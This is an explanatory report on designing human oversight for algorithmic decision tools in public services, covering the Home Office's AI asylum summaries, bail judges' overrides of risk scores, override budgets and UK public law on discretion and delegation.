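A language model can change what an official knows about a case without giving any opinion on it. Suppose an asylum seeker mentions on page 31 of a 50-page interview transcript that police arrested her brother, who belonged to the same party as her. The model's summary describes her journey and the threats against her accurately, but leaves out the brother. A caseworker who relies on the summary may find the claim thin and refuse it, without having seen any recommendation they could override.

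Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, now uses two such tools to help caseworkers decide asylum claims. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search answers questions from official notes on conditions in other countries, which already condense the evidence. Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a report by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend them. The report points out that both generate new text and can therefore reframe or omit relevant facts. The group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English creates further risks of misinterpretation.

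#### The Home Office trials

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots that ran between May and December 2024. Some decision-makers used a tool and others worked as usual:

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with and without the tool | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
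| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Users surveyed who would continue | 65% | 54% |
| Visible effect on decision quality | None | None |

The 23 minutes saved were a 32 percent reduction, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 49 minutes instead of 72. Policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes when staff wrote the decision. Staff reported all of these times. The offices took part because they were available, so they may not represent other offices.

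The finding on quality is weaker than it looks, because technical specialists read every case summary before staff could use it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot tested decisions made with summaries that had passed an expert check, and that check would be expensive to repeat for every claim. The evaluation also does not report how many decisions the reviewers sampled, and the scoring system they used has since produced conflicting figures. According to *An inspection of asylum casework*, a report by the independent borders inspectorate, inspectors calculated from the Home Office's quality scores that 54 percent of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, while the Home Office's own analysis gave 62 percent. The evaluation could therefore easily have missed a small effect of the summaries on quality.

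None of the staff interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This offers some reassurance that they were not consciously deferring to the summaries, but they could not report how their decisions were affected by facts they never saw. About 23 percent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. In a survey answered by only 26 people, 42 percent thought the summaries contained the right amount of information.

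Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister then responsible, said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that the pilot measured time spent reviewing transcripts, so staff could save time only to the extent that the summary replaced the transcript. The objection is serious but not conclusive, because users said the summary worked as a refresher, and someone who already knows the outline of a case may read the transcript faster. The pilot's results can't show whether staff read faster or skipped pages. The Home Office could test this by asking staff about facts that appear in the transcript but not in the summary.

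#### After the pilot

Policy search reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025, and case summaries followed in April 2026. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. Illingworth reports that 139 passed and 45 failed, or 22 percent. If the sample was random, the true failure rate was probably between 17 and 28 percent. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30 of them, which is 15 percent of the original sample. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 percent, but the comparison is difficult because the standards may have differed.

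The sample is also very small. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (Electronic Immigration Network, 2026) puts the 203 summaries at about 0.3 percent of an estimated 70,000 cases in those months. Staff can report errors in case summaries to an inbox, but Illingworth found that it received seven reports in four months. This could mean that the summaries were good, that caseworkers missed the errors, or that they had no time to report them. The minister confirmed in August that testing of the policy search tool had stopped.

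The time savings have not produced an obvious increase in decisions. Open Rights Group found that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42 percent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29 percent longer, according to Electronic Immigration Network. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims also affect these figures, so they don't show that the tool slowed officials down. But they are a reason to doubt that the total time saved equals 23 minutes multiplied by the number of cases.

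In October 2026, Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* described a report that the borders inspectorate was considering an investigation. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make every decision and that it would publish updated evaluations.

### Source links, omission checks and the full file

The pilot's case summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the tool simple, and some staff said this limited the time they saved. A link beside each statement would let a caseworker check in seconds whether the claimant said it, which should catch invented or distorted facts. Links do little to reveal omissions. If an interview contains 12 important facts and the summary has 11, a caseworker can follow all 11 links, find every statement correct and still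 not know about the twelfth.

To find omissions, someone has to start from the transcript. A specialist could list its important facts before seeing the summary, then compare the two. The Home Office's marking form includes a question on whether a summary leaves out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low score on this question cannot by itself fail the summary. A summary fails if it is not useful for orientation or scores poorly for factual consistency. An omission can make a summary less useful, but a fluent summary that leaves out the brother's arrest might still pass.

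The claimant is best placed to notice that omission. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that also calls for the tools to be suspended, states that claimants are not told about the use of AI and cannot see or correct the summaries. Letting them do so would take more time and add translation costs, and they might not know which facts matter in law, but they know what happened without relying on the transcript.

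Giving staff access to the full file is necessary but doesn't ensure that they read it. Alsherif and Deen note that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's output against the original material, so the quality of the check depends on each person. Reading the transcript before the summary would address this more directly, for the same reason that a caseworker should form a view before seeing a score. This would lose some of the time saved, though a summary could still help an official who returns to the file weeks later. An official who conducted the interview may notice a gap in the summary even then, but a colleague who takes over the case has no memory of the interview to rely on. The inspectorate counted 882 decision-makers who left between April 2024 and May 2025.

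#### A social worker's near miss

*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people who work on or with AI in British public services. One of them described a social worker who had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different". The interviewee said that if the social worker had not read it, the person concerned might not have received the right care plan.

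She avoided the error by checking, which supports keeping a knowledgeable person close to the source. But the account is second-hand and doesn't show how often such errors get through. Lyu and colleagues found that council discussions of AI rarely cover error rates, and that measures of its adoption include little about near misses. An agency that doesn't record near misses knows only about the harms people later complain about.

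#### Drafts and the planner's screen

Unlike a summary, a draft decision contains a conclusion and reasons, so the official has to find grounds for changing a text that already reads as finished. Inspectors found that asylum staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot for this work. A special educational needs practitioner interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said parents fear their children's plans "will start looking the same". An agency can reduce both risks by requiring the official to enter the outcome and the main reasons before the software drafts anything.

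*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a tool for British planning offices that divides the work into pieces an official can check. Planning authorities have to publish application documents but protect the personal information in them. The tool fills in details such as a document's title and date, lists personal information that staff may need to remove, and marks features on drawings. Malmqvist and Barber call the design "AI in the loop" because the planner remains the main actor and the software assists.

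The planner sees suggested details beside the document, corrects them and saves the record. For personal information, the planner confirms each item before the software removes it. For a site plan, the planner chooses what to look for, such as a north arrow, and the software draws a box around it. A simple written rule then checks, for example, that the plan has an arrow and an accepted scale. The planner can confirm or override the result. The pilot has no general chatbot.

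In a controlled test on documents from two authorities, the median time per document fell from 65 to 35 seconds, and users accepted 92 percent of suggestions. A high acceptance rate could mean good suggestions or careless clicking, so the accepted suggestions need to be compared with independently checked answers. The design handles false suggestions better than omissions. The software found 92 percent of signatures in the test documents. At that rate, if a batch contained 100 signatures and planners only confirmed the items on the list, the authority would publish the eight or so that the software missed, so planners still have to look at the page itself. Four authorities then began a live pilot in autumn 2025. The tool supports clerical work, where it is easy to see whether a signature is present, and does not decide whether someone may build a house.

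### When there is no time for the safeguard

Most of these safeguards take time, and staff may dislike them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, cites earlier findings that too much interruption can increase mental effort, worsen performance and reduce trust. *Decision-making in the Age of the Algorithm*, an older guide from the British innovation foundation Nesta, drew on interviews with frontline staff and found that more than a third ignored their predictive tool. Few deferred to it, apparently because training had strongly discouraged this. Some feared that deference would grow as the tool became routine. The guide recommends "constructive friction" between human and machine judgement, but warns that busy staff resist tools that add steps.

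Asylum caseworkers are under this kind of pressure. In the inspectorate's July 2025 survey of 252 decision-makers, 84 percent said senior managers put quantity before quality, and 86 percent disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Managers raised productivity targets that month, although no core unit was meeting its quality target. Following an instruction to read every page makes those productivity targets harder to meet, and a caseworker who skips the transcript may notice only the time saved.

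An agency therefore has to set aside staff time for the safeguards it designs. If recording a first view takes three minutes, doing so for all 1,000 claims would take the benefits office 50 hours a month. Requiring it only for the 150 claims above the threshold would take seven and a half hours, but caseworkers could then infer from the request that the score was high. Adding 150 randomly chosen claims from below the threshold would make that inference less reliable and bring the total to 15 hours. The office would have to lower caseworkers' targets to allow for those hours, or some caseworkers would type the same few words into the box every time.

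## Officials' knowledge as input, and rules for overriding

The benefits office can use a caseworker's first view of a claim as an input to the score, as well as to check whether the score changed the caseworker's mind. Caseworkers observe and rate, and a formula combines their ratings with the recorded data, so nobody has to weigh a whole file in their head. The ratings will not cover some facts, so the office also needs rules for when a caseworker may override the result.

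### People rate and a formula combines

This design came out of a long argument among psychologists about whether clinicians or statistics predict behaviour better. In a 1966 review, Jack Sawyer separated collecting information from combining it, a distinction the argument had blurred. An interviewer's impression of a patient is information that a person collected, even if a formula then combines it with a test score. The research he reviewed favoured formulas for combining information, even when the clinicians had seen the formula's prediction before making their own.

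In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) argued that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at integrating it. In one study he describes, expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

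Dawes also compiled comparisons of people and formulas using the same facts. The figures below are correlations with the actual outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The "model of the person" is a formula that imitates someone's past predictions. The regression is a formula fitted to known outcomes and tested on other cases.

| What they predicted | People | Model of the person | Equal weights | Regression |
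|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

People came last in every row, even behind formulas that copied them. Unlike a formula, a person weighs the facts differently from one case to the next. Adding up the facts with equal weights beat the regression in three of the four rows, because those samples were small. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 to 20 past cases for each fact to do better than equal ones.

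Later research did not overturn the pattern. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64, clinicians in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used, plus more.

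They also describe a 1941 study that closely matches Sawyer's idea. Psychiatric staff rated schizophrenic patients on 30 items before electroshock therapy, and a scale combined the ratings using weights chosen by judgement. The scale predicted the outcome correctly for about 81 percent of the 343 patients, while the staff's own forecasts were right for about 45 percent. Staff from the same hospital also judged the outcomes, which probably made the staff's forecasts look more accurate than they were.

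#### Choosing a bullet in Denver

In Dawes's best example of a public decision, the Denver police wanted in 1974 to replace their standard round-nosed bullet with a hollow-point one that they said was better at stopping an attacker. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said it caused far worse injuries. Each side brought its own ballistics experts and argued for a particular bullet.

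The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman divided the decision between policymakers and ballistics experts. The policymakers chose the criteria, which were stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The experts then rated the bullets on each criterion, without saying which bullet they would choose. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. The formula picked a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure people than either the standard bullet or the one the police had wanted. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

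Equal weighting was less neutral than it sounds, because it in effect counted bullet penetration twice. The risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders turned out to be almost the same thing, since both depend on how far a bullet penetrates. A benefits office that asks caseworkers to rate both "missing documents" and "incomplete evidence" would also count almost the same thing twice without noticing.

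### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

An agency that wants to use its officials' knowledge has to decide what to ask them. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) compared asking people for a full forecast, the usual approach, with asking them how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that only they have.

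Suppose the benefits office needs to predict a claimant's monthly income. Let *u* be the part of the answer that follows from the payslips, which the algorithm has, and *v* the part that depends on something the caseworker learned by telephone. The caseworker makes a random error *e* in handling each part:

Full forecast: u + v + e₁ + e₂

Adjustment: v + e₂

The algorithm has already worked out *u*, so the caseworker's own estimate of it adds only the error *e₁*. Suppose the payslips point to £1,400 and the caseworker has heard that shorter hours will cost the claimant £200. If the caseworker's typical error is £150 in reading payslips and £50 in judging the effect of the shorter hours, and the two errors are independent, the full forecast measures the £200 cut with a typical error of √(150² + 50²), or about £158. The adjustment's typical error is £50.

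Ibrahim and colleagues prove that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions whenever people make random errors of this kind. The advantage grows with the errors people make in handling the public data, shrinks with the errors they make in using their private information, and disappears for someone who is perfectly consistent. Controlled experiments with students and online workers supported these results. But caseworkers would need to know more than those participants did about what information the algorithm already uses. If it uses the latest payslip and that payslip already shows the shorter hours, a caseworker who takes off £200 for them counts them twice.

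The question also matters because people tend to settle between their own prediction and the algorithm's. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025) proposes that they average the two, using the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. A caseworker who always takes the midpoint would put the income in the example above at £1,300, which is £100 too high. If the caseworker had no private information on the next claim and misread a payslip, taking the midpoint would make the algorithm's good forecast worse. Asking only for an adjustment makes it normal for caseworkers to say they have nothing to add.

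### Prejudice and gaming in the ratings

A formula that uses human ratings inherits any errors in them. Suppose caseworkers rate from 0 to 3 how well the documents explain a claimant's income, and each point lowers the score by six percentage points. If they give lodgers one point less than private tenants for equally good documents, a lodger who should have scored 17 percent scores 23 and crosses the 20 percent threshold. The formula will disadvantage every lodger rated this way, more consistently than a prejudiced caseworker would.

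The office could discover the problem from outcomes, since the lodgers it investigated would have correct claims more often than their scores implied. This check fails if investigators see the ratings and search harder where they are low. A more direct test is to give several caseworkers the same documents with the name and type of tenancy changed, then compare the ratings.

Narrow questions leave less room for prejudice. The answer to "Does the letter give dates and amounts?" is easier to check than the answer to "Is the claimant credible?" Vague ratings can still predict well, as they did in the electroshock scale, which included an item on whether the patient had an anal or an oral character. A public agency would have trouble defending an item like that to a claimant, however well it predicted.

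Caseworkers can also choose a rating to get the result they want. A caseworker who wants to pay a claim that scores 25 percent can raise its rating by one point, which lowers the score to 19 percent, and the records show no override. The loan officers who altered the data they entered into an AI system did much the same. An office can look for this by counting the claims on each side of the threshold. For example, 40 claims at 19 percent and five at 21 percent would be suspicious. Hiding the weights from caseworkers makes gaming harder, but it also prevents them from explaining a score to a claimant. Giving them an open way to disagree may help more.

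### The professor with a broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began the modern argument, described a case in which anyone would abandon the formula. A sociologist's equation gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. The equation doesn't account for broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one, but this fact alone is enough to override the prediction.

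Rare but decisive facts, known as "broken legs", are hard to build into a model in advance. If one turns up in three benefit claims a year, the office would wait almost seven years for the 20 cases that Dawes's rule of thumb requires, and there may be hundreds of such facts. Thea Snow describes an imaginary social worker who escalated a case because of one such fact, the way a mother behaved on the phone.

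A formula that ignores an obvious fact looks stupid, and people may stop using it as a result. Dawes describes a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis that did better than any known clinician. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor still stopped using it because it made obvious errors.

Officials may see too many "broken legs", or exceptional facts that justify overriding the formula. Suppose the formula is right in 90 percent of ordinary cases, and an official finds 25 exceptions, of which five are real. Overriding all 25 corrects the five, which the official will remember. But among the other 20, it corrects two errors by luck and creates 18 new ones, so the official would have done better never to override.

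### Sixty-two bail judges

The best evidence on how often officials find real exceptions comes from Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and for the risk of missing court. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12 percent of the release recommendations and 54 percent of the detention recommendations, or 18 percent overall.

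A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, so comparing misconduct rates alone would make leniency look like poor judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

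Judges had detained some of those low-scoring people, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix. One judge might have released 90 percent of the low-scoring group and seen 16 percent of those released commit misconduct, while a second released 95 percent and saw 17 percent. Extending a straight line through those two points gives 18 percent for a judge who released everyone. If the rate among people released by the judge being evaluated was 20 percent, that judge's overrides led to a misconduct rate two points higher than the algorithm would have produced.

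On average, the real judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The 10 percent who beat the algorithm were both more accurate and fairer.

#### What set the better judges apart

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar scores and for defendants who looked alike on paper. They were also similar in age, politics and years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. An agency that monitors only override rates therefore could not tell the better judges from the worse ones.

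Angelova and colleagues found the difference by modelling the judges' own decisions, as Dawes's sources had done with clinicians. The worse judges did less well than the model of themselves, like the people in Dawes's table. The better judges outperformed theirs, which suggests they were using relevant facts missing from the recorded data.

The worse judges gave too much weight to factors that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They set money bail more often, whereas the better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. When the researchers asked judges what mattered in setting money bail, the worse ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the better ones on mental health,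 substance abuse and the defendant's finances.

An agency may be unable to identify its best officials reliably enough to let only them override. In this study, about six judges would qualify, but the estimates for individuals were too imprecise to show which ones, even after more than three years of data. Teaching all officials what the better judges look for seems more practical, and Angelova and colleagues suggest starting with defendants' finances.

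The judges also had unusually little to work with. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included questions to the defendant. The call workers in Allegheny County, who heard the call and could open the records, had a better chance of finding a real exception. Bail law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so one measure could capture most of what they were supposed to achieve. In sentencing or child protection, an override that looks like a bad prediction may be a reasonable decision for another reason.

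### Grounds for overriding

An agency can use all this to write override rules before launch. The benefits office might sort disagreements by cause. If an input is wrong, the caseworker should correct it and let the system recalculate the score. If the caseworker thinks the algorithm gives too much weight to irregular income, the complaint applies to every claim with such income and should go to whoever maintains the model. The caseworker could override the score only because of a fact about the claim that the algorithm does not use, and would have to name that fact.

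A fixed list of permitted facts would defeat the purpose of allowing overrides, because nobody can list in advance every unusual fact that might justify one. The office could instead set two conditions for using a fact: another caseworker should be able to verify it, and the first caseworker should be willing to make the same decision for anyone else in the same position. A story the caseworker heard that morning about a different claimant fails the first condition because it is not a fact about this claim.

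Agencies often require a supervisor to approve overrides, which can tilt them in one direction. In the bail study, pretrial officers could recommend departing from the algorithm in specific situations if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always to recommend harsher treatment. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes something similar in US immigration detention. After the government's tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers became only slightly more willing to release people against its advice, and supervisors became more likely to overrule those who did.

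Public pressure can have the same effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that bail judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. They likely feared blame for deviating. So if the benefits office requires a signature to pay a flagged claim, it should also require one to investigate an unflagged claim, unless it has openly decided that one kind of mistake is worse.

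### Reasons for agreeing as well as departing

In many systems, officials must give a reason only when they depart from the recommendation. This makes agreeing easier for a busy caseworker and leaves the office with records that are nearly useless for improving the model.

Suppose the algorithm flags 100 claims that each include an employer's letter, which it cannot read. Caseworkers find the letter convincing in 30 cases and pay those claims. They investigate the other 70 and find seven incorrect. If caseworkers explain only their overrides, the office learns that the 30 paid claims had letters, but not whether paying them was right, because it never investigated them. It has findings on the other 70 but doesn't know that they also had letters.

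If caseworkers note the letter every time, the office can see that only 10 percent of the investigated claims with letters were incorrect, which is half the threshold. The 30 claims with the most convincing letters were probably safer still. The office should make "employer's letter" an input, so that caseworkers no longer need to override because of one. To record such facts, a short question would be enough, such as "Which fact outside the score mattered most?", with "none" as a possible answer and the same wording whichever way the caseworker decides.

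The records also let officials find out how good their exceptions are. Dawes recommends that clinicians write down their predictions about their own patients in advance, so that the failures are as easy to remember as the successes. Grove and Meehl point out that this takes little extra work, since someone only has to tally hits and misses on predictions clinicians already make. The benefits office would also need to investigate a random sample of the claims that caseworkers paid against advice.

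Staff may accept the system more readily if they can see that their corrections have an effect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Nesta's *Human vs Machine* likewise suggests giving social workers a way to report apparent errors, to increase their trust in the tool and their use of it. Greater trust helps only if the tool deserves it. An agency that collects reports and ignores them will probably lose its staff's goodwill quickly.

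### A budget of overrides

An agency could also limit how many times officials may override. A limit keeps some control with the people who set the threshold, and it forces officials to save their overrides for cases that matter. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how someone should use a limited number of overrides.

In their model, a caseworker has *K* overrides to use over *T* periods. In each period, two households arrive and there is one place in supported housing. The default rule gives it to the household in greater need. Overriding the rule produces a gain if the other household would benefit more; otherwise the gain is zero. The caseworker sees the current period's gain but not future ones.

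Let W(t, k) be the total extra benefit the caseworker can expect from *k* overrides with *t* periods left. Using one now is worthwhile if:

gain now ≥ W(t − 1, k) − W(t − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of saving an override. Suppose a caseworker has one override to use over two periods, half of all cases offer a gain, and those gains average 10. In the last period the caseworker should use the override for any gain, so saving it until then is worth 0.5 × 10, or 5. In the first period the caseworker should therefore use it only for a gain of 5 or more, and pass up a gain of 4 even though it would help someone today.

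Longer examples depend on how the gains vary. If each gain is equally likely to be 4 or 16, the cutoffs are:

| Periods left | Overrides left | Override now if the gain is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 |

With three periods and two overrides, even the gain of 4 is worth taking. The benefit of waiting to override can be small. With two periods and one override, a caseworker who follows the rule gains 7.75 on average, while one who overrides at the first opportunity gains 7.5.

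Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying every gain by the same amount doesn't change how often the caseworker should override, because the cutoff rises or falls in proportion. The frequency depends on the shape of the distribution. If every gain is exactly 10, a caseworker with two periods and one override should use it in the first period whenever there is a gain, which is half the time. If nine gains in ten are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 91, the average is still 10 and the cutoff is still 5, but the caseworker should override in the first period only 5 percent of the time. An agency whose exceptions are mostly broken legs should therefore expect long stretches without overrides, and shouldn't assume that staff have stopped thinking.

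#### Homeless services in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St. Louis, Missouri, between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there placed homeless households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to predict the caseworkers' usual choice, and counted every departure from its prediction as an override. The caseworkers used their professional judgement and had no scoring tool, so these "overrides" are exceptions to their own habits rather than rejections of a recommendation.

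The exceptions varied with the supply of places. In weeks with about four more departures than usual from transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing were 19 percent lower. The odds of an exception in the household's favour were 10 percent higher, though that result could be due to chance. The odds of an exception were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Exceptions were less common in November and December than in October, when the US government's financial year begins.

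Caseworkers used more exceptions early in the week and the year, as the model predicts when gains are fairly similar across households. But Pokharel and colleagues warn that these calendar results are only descriptive. Households that wait over a weekend may be in worse shape by Monday, which would produce more exceptions even if nobody were rationing them. The link between exceptions and free places isn't specific evidence for their model either, since it would also appear if caseworkers simply responded to scarcity. The data don't measure how much each household gained, so we can't tell from them whether caseworkers used their exceptions well.

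#### Should an agency set a quota?

The model describes a caseworker who knows exactly how much an override would achieve, but most of the bail judges did not know this. A quota would limit the harm from bad overrides by officials like them, but it would also restrict the few whose overrides help, and the evidence gives an agency no reliable way to set a different quota for each person.

A quota also treats claimants unequally for reasons unrelated to their cases. Suppose each caseworker may override ten times a month. A tenant with a convincing letter on the 3rd gets paid at once, while a tenant with the same letter on the 28th waits six weeks because the allowance has run out. Even a caseworker who follows the model perfectly will pass up overrides with small but real benefits early in the month to save them for cases with larger ones. Where the law gives officials discretion, it is doubtful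 that an agency may ration it this way.

Places in transitional housing were scarce in St. Louis, so when a household moved up to one, another household could not have it. Showing caseworkers how many places are likely to open next month, as Pokharel and colleagues' advice on timing implies, would help them decide whether to wait. A benefits caseworker who overrides a flag and pays the claim doesn't use up a scarce place, and the override saves an investigation. If the office is worried about careless overrides, it could check a caseworker's recent files after the tenth override in a month and still allow more.

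## Legal duties that reach the design stage

An agency can't look only at efficiency when deciding whether to ration overrides, because the law may require officials to consider each case. Most public law applies to the finished decision. A claimant can ask a court to review whether the official had the power to make it, considered the right things and followed a fair procedure. Fewer duties apply at the setting stage, when the agency chooses the target, the data and the threshold, and these duties vary considerably between countries.

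### A £25 threshold and the duty to listen

In the late 1960s, a British ministry with discretion to give firms grants for new equipment decided to refuse grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and argued that the ministry could not bind itself to such a rule. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the ministry in 1970. A public body with discretion may apply a general rule, but it unlawfully fetters that discretion if it won't listen to anyone with something new to say.

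By this standard, the benefits office may set a 20 percent threshold before it sees any claims, but it may not order caseworkers to investigate every claim above the threshold whatever the documents show. A limit on the number of overrides is risky for the same reason, because a caseworker who has reached it can no longer act on new evidence. Courts have applied the rule unevenly. Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that some judges have allowed policies a smaller role than this standard does, while others have let officials apply a policy almost automatically.

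In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) suggests that, under the rule, an agency may be able to use AI only as an aid when exercising some discretionary powers. An example is a triage system that flags concerns for a person to examine. The official would have to exercise meaningful oversight, have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and consider all the relevant data. Sales adds that consistency also has legal value. People sometimes have a right to have their applications decided according to the agency's own policy, so an agency may have to justify departing from its threshold as well as following it.

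Anyone who wants a court to strike down a whole policy faces a harder test. According to Sales, the Supreme Court held in 2021 that it must be clear from the outset that the policy will lead to unlawful treatment in "a material and identifiable number of cases". A court might strike down a strict list of support categories that omits the right one for up to 100 of every 1,000 applicants. It probably would not strike down a threshold that only produces a recommendation, because caseworkers can still decide each case lawfully.

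### Delegation and the final decision

English law also requires that a power be exercised by the person to whom Parliament gave it. The main exception comes from *Carltona* (1943), in which the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers could not personally make every decision the law assigned to them. Civil servants may therefore decide in a minister's name.

Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that a rule against handing over decisions is a poor way to keep officials in charge of an algorithm's design, because courts look mainly at who makes the final decision.

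Two cases show how much influence the law lets others have over an official's decision. In *Lavender*, the housing minister refused permission to extract minerals unless the agriculture minister did not object. The court ruled this unlawful because the housing minister had let a colleague's objection decide the matter. In *New College London*, colleges issued certificates to foreign students who then applied for visas. The Supreme Court found no improper delegation because immigration officials kept "the last word" and refused a significant number of applicants who had certificates. Butler compares those certificates to the output of a decision-support system. If caseworkers can depart from the score, and sometimes do, a court would probably accept the arrangement, even if a software company had chosen the target and the threshold.

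Courts also tend to ask whether an official can delegate a power as a whole. Since no minister could personally handle thousands of cases, courts usually allow it, and the few choices a minister could easily make are delegated along with the rest. Butler thinks algorithms make this approach outdated. A senior official can't review every caseworker's decisions, but could decide what the system predicts and which errors matter most.

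He finds an alternative in *Noon v Matthews*, a 2014 case about the body that manages the River Cam in Cambridge. Its members had adopted a policy of prosecuting unlawful punt operators, and a river manager decided whom to prosecute. The High Court held that the members had to set the policy themselves but could leave decisions about individual prosecutions to the manager. The same reasoning would let an agency automate even final decisions if accountable officials had made the important design choices themselves.

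Higher courts have not adopted this approach, and Butler doubts that they will. These courts give little weight to how serious a decision is unless the statute also suggests that the minister must make it personally. In *Skinner*, the Court of Appeal held that a minister did not have to approve breath-testing equipment personally, although its accuracy could determine whether the police arrested an innocent driver. If ministers can leave that choice to others, a court seems unlikely to make them choose an algorithm's error rates themselves. Butler suggests that Parliament may have to legislate instead.

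The exception for civil servants probably does not cover private companies either. An agency that buys software therefore has a reason to add an official who signs each decision, whether or not that official understands how the software works.

### The *Tameside* duty to inquire

A more promising duty, which comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester, concerns what a public body must find out before it acts. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, which admit pupils of all abilities. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had to select pupils before term began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

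The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

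Samiul Huq's *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) argues that this duty applies to decisions made with AI. (He is not the Aziz Huq who proposed a right to a good decision.) Where a system materially influences the outcome, he would require reasonable inquiry into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How much inquiry is reasonable would depend on the statute and on how heavily the agency relies on the system.

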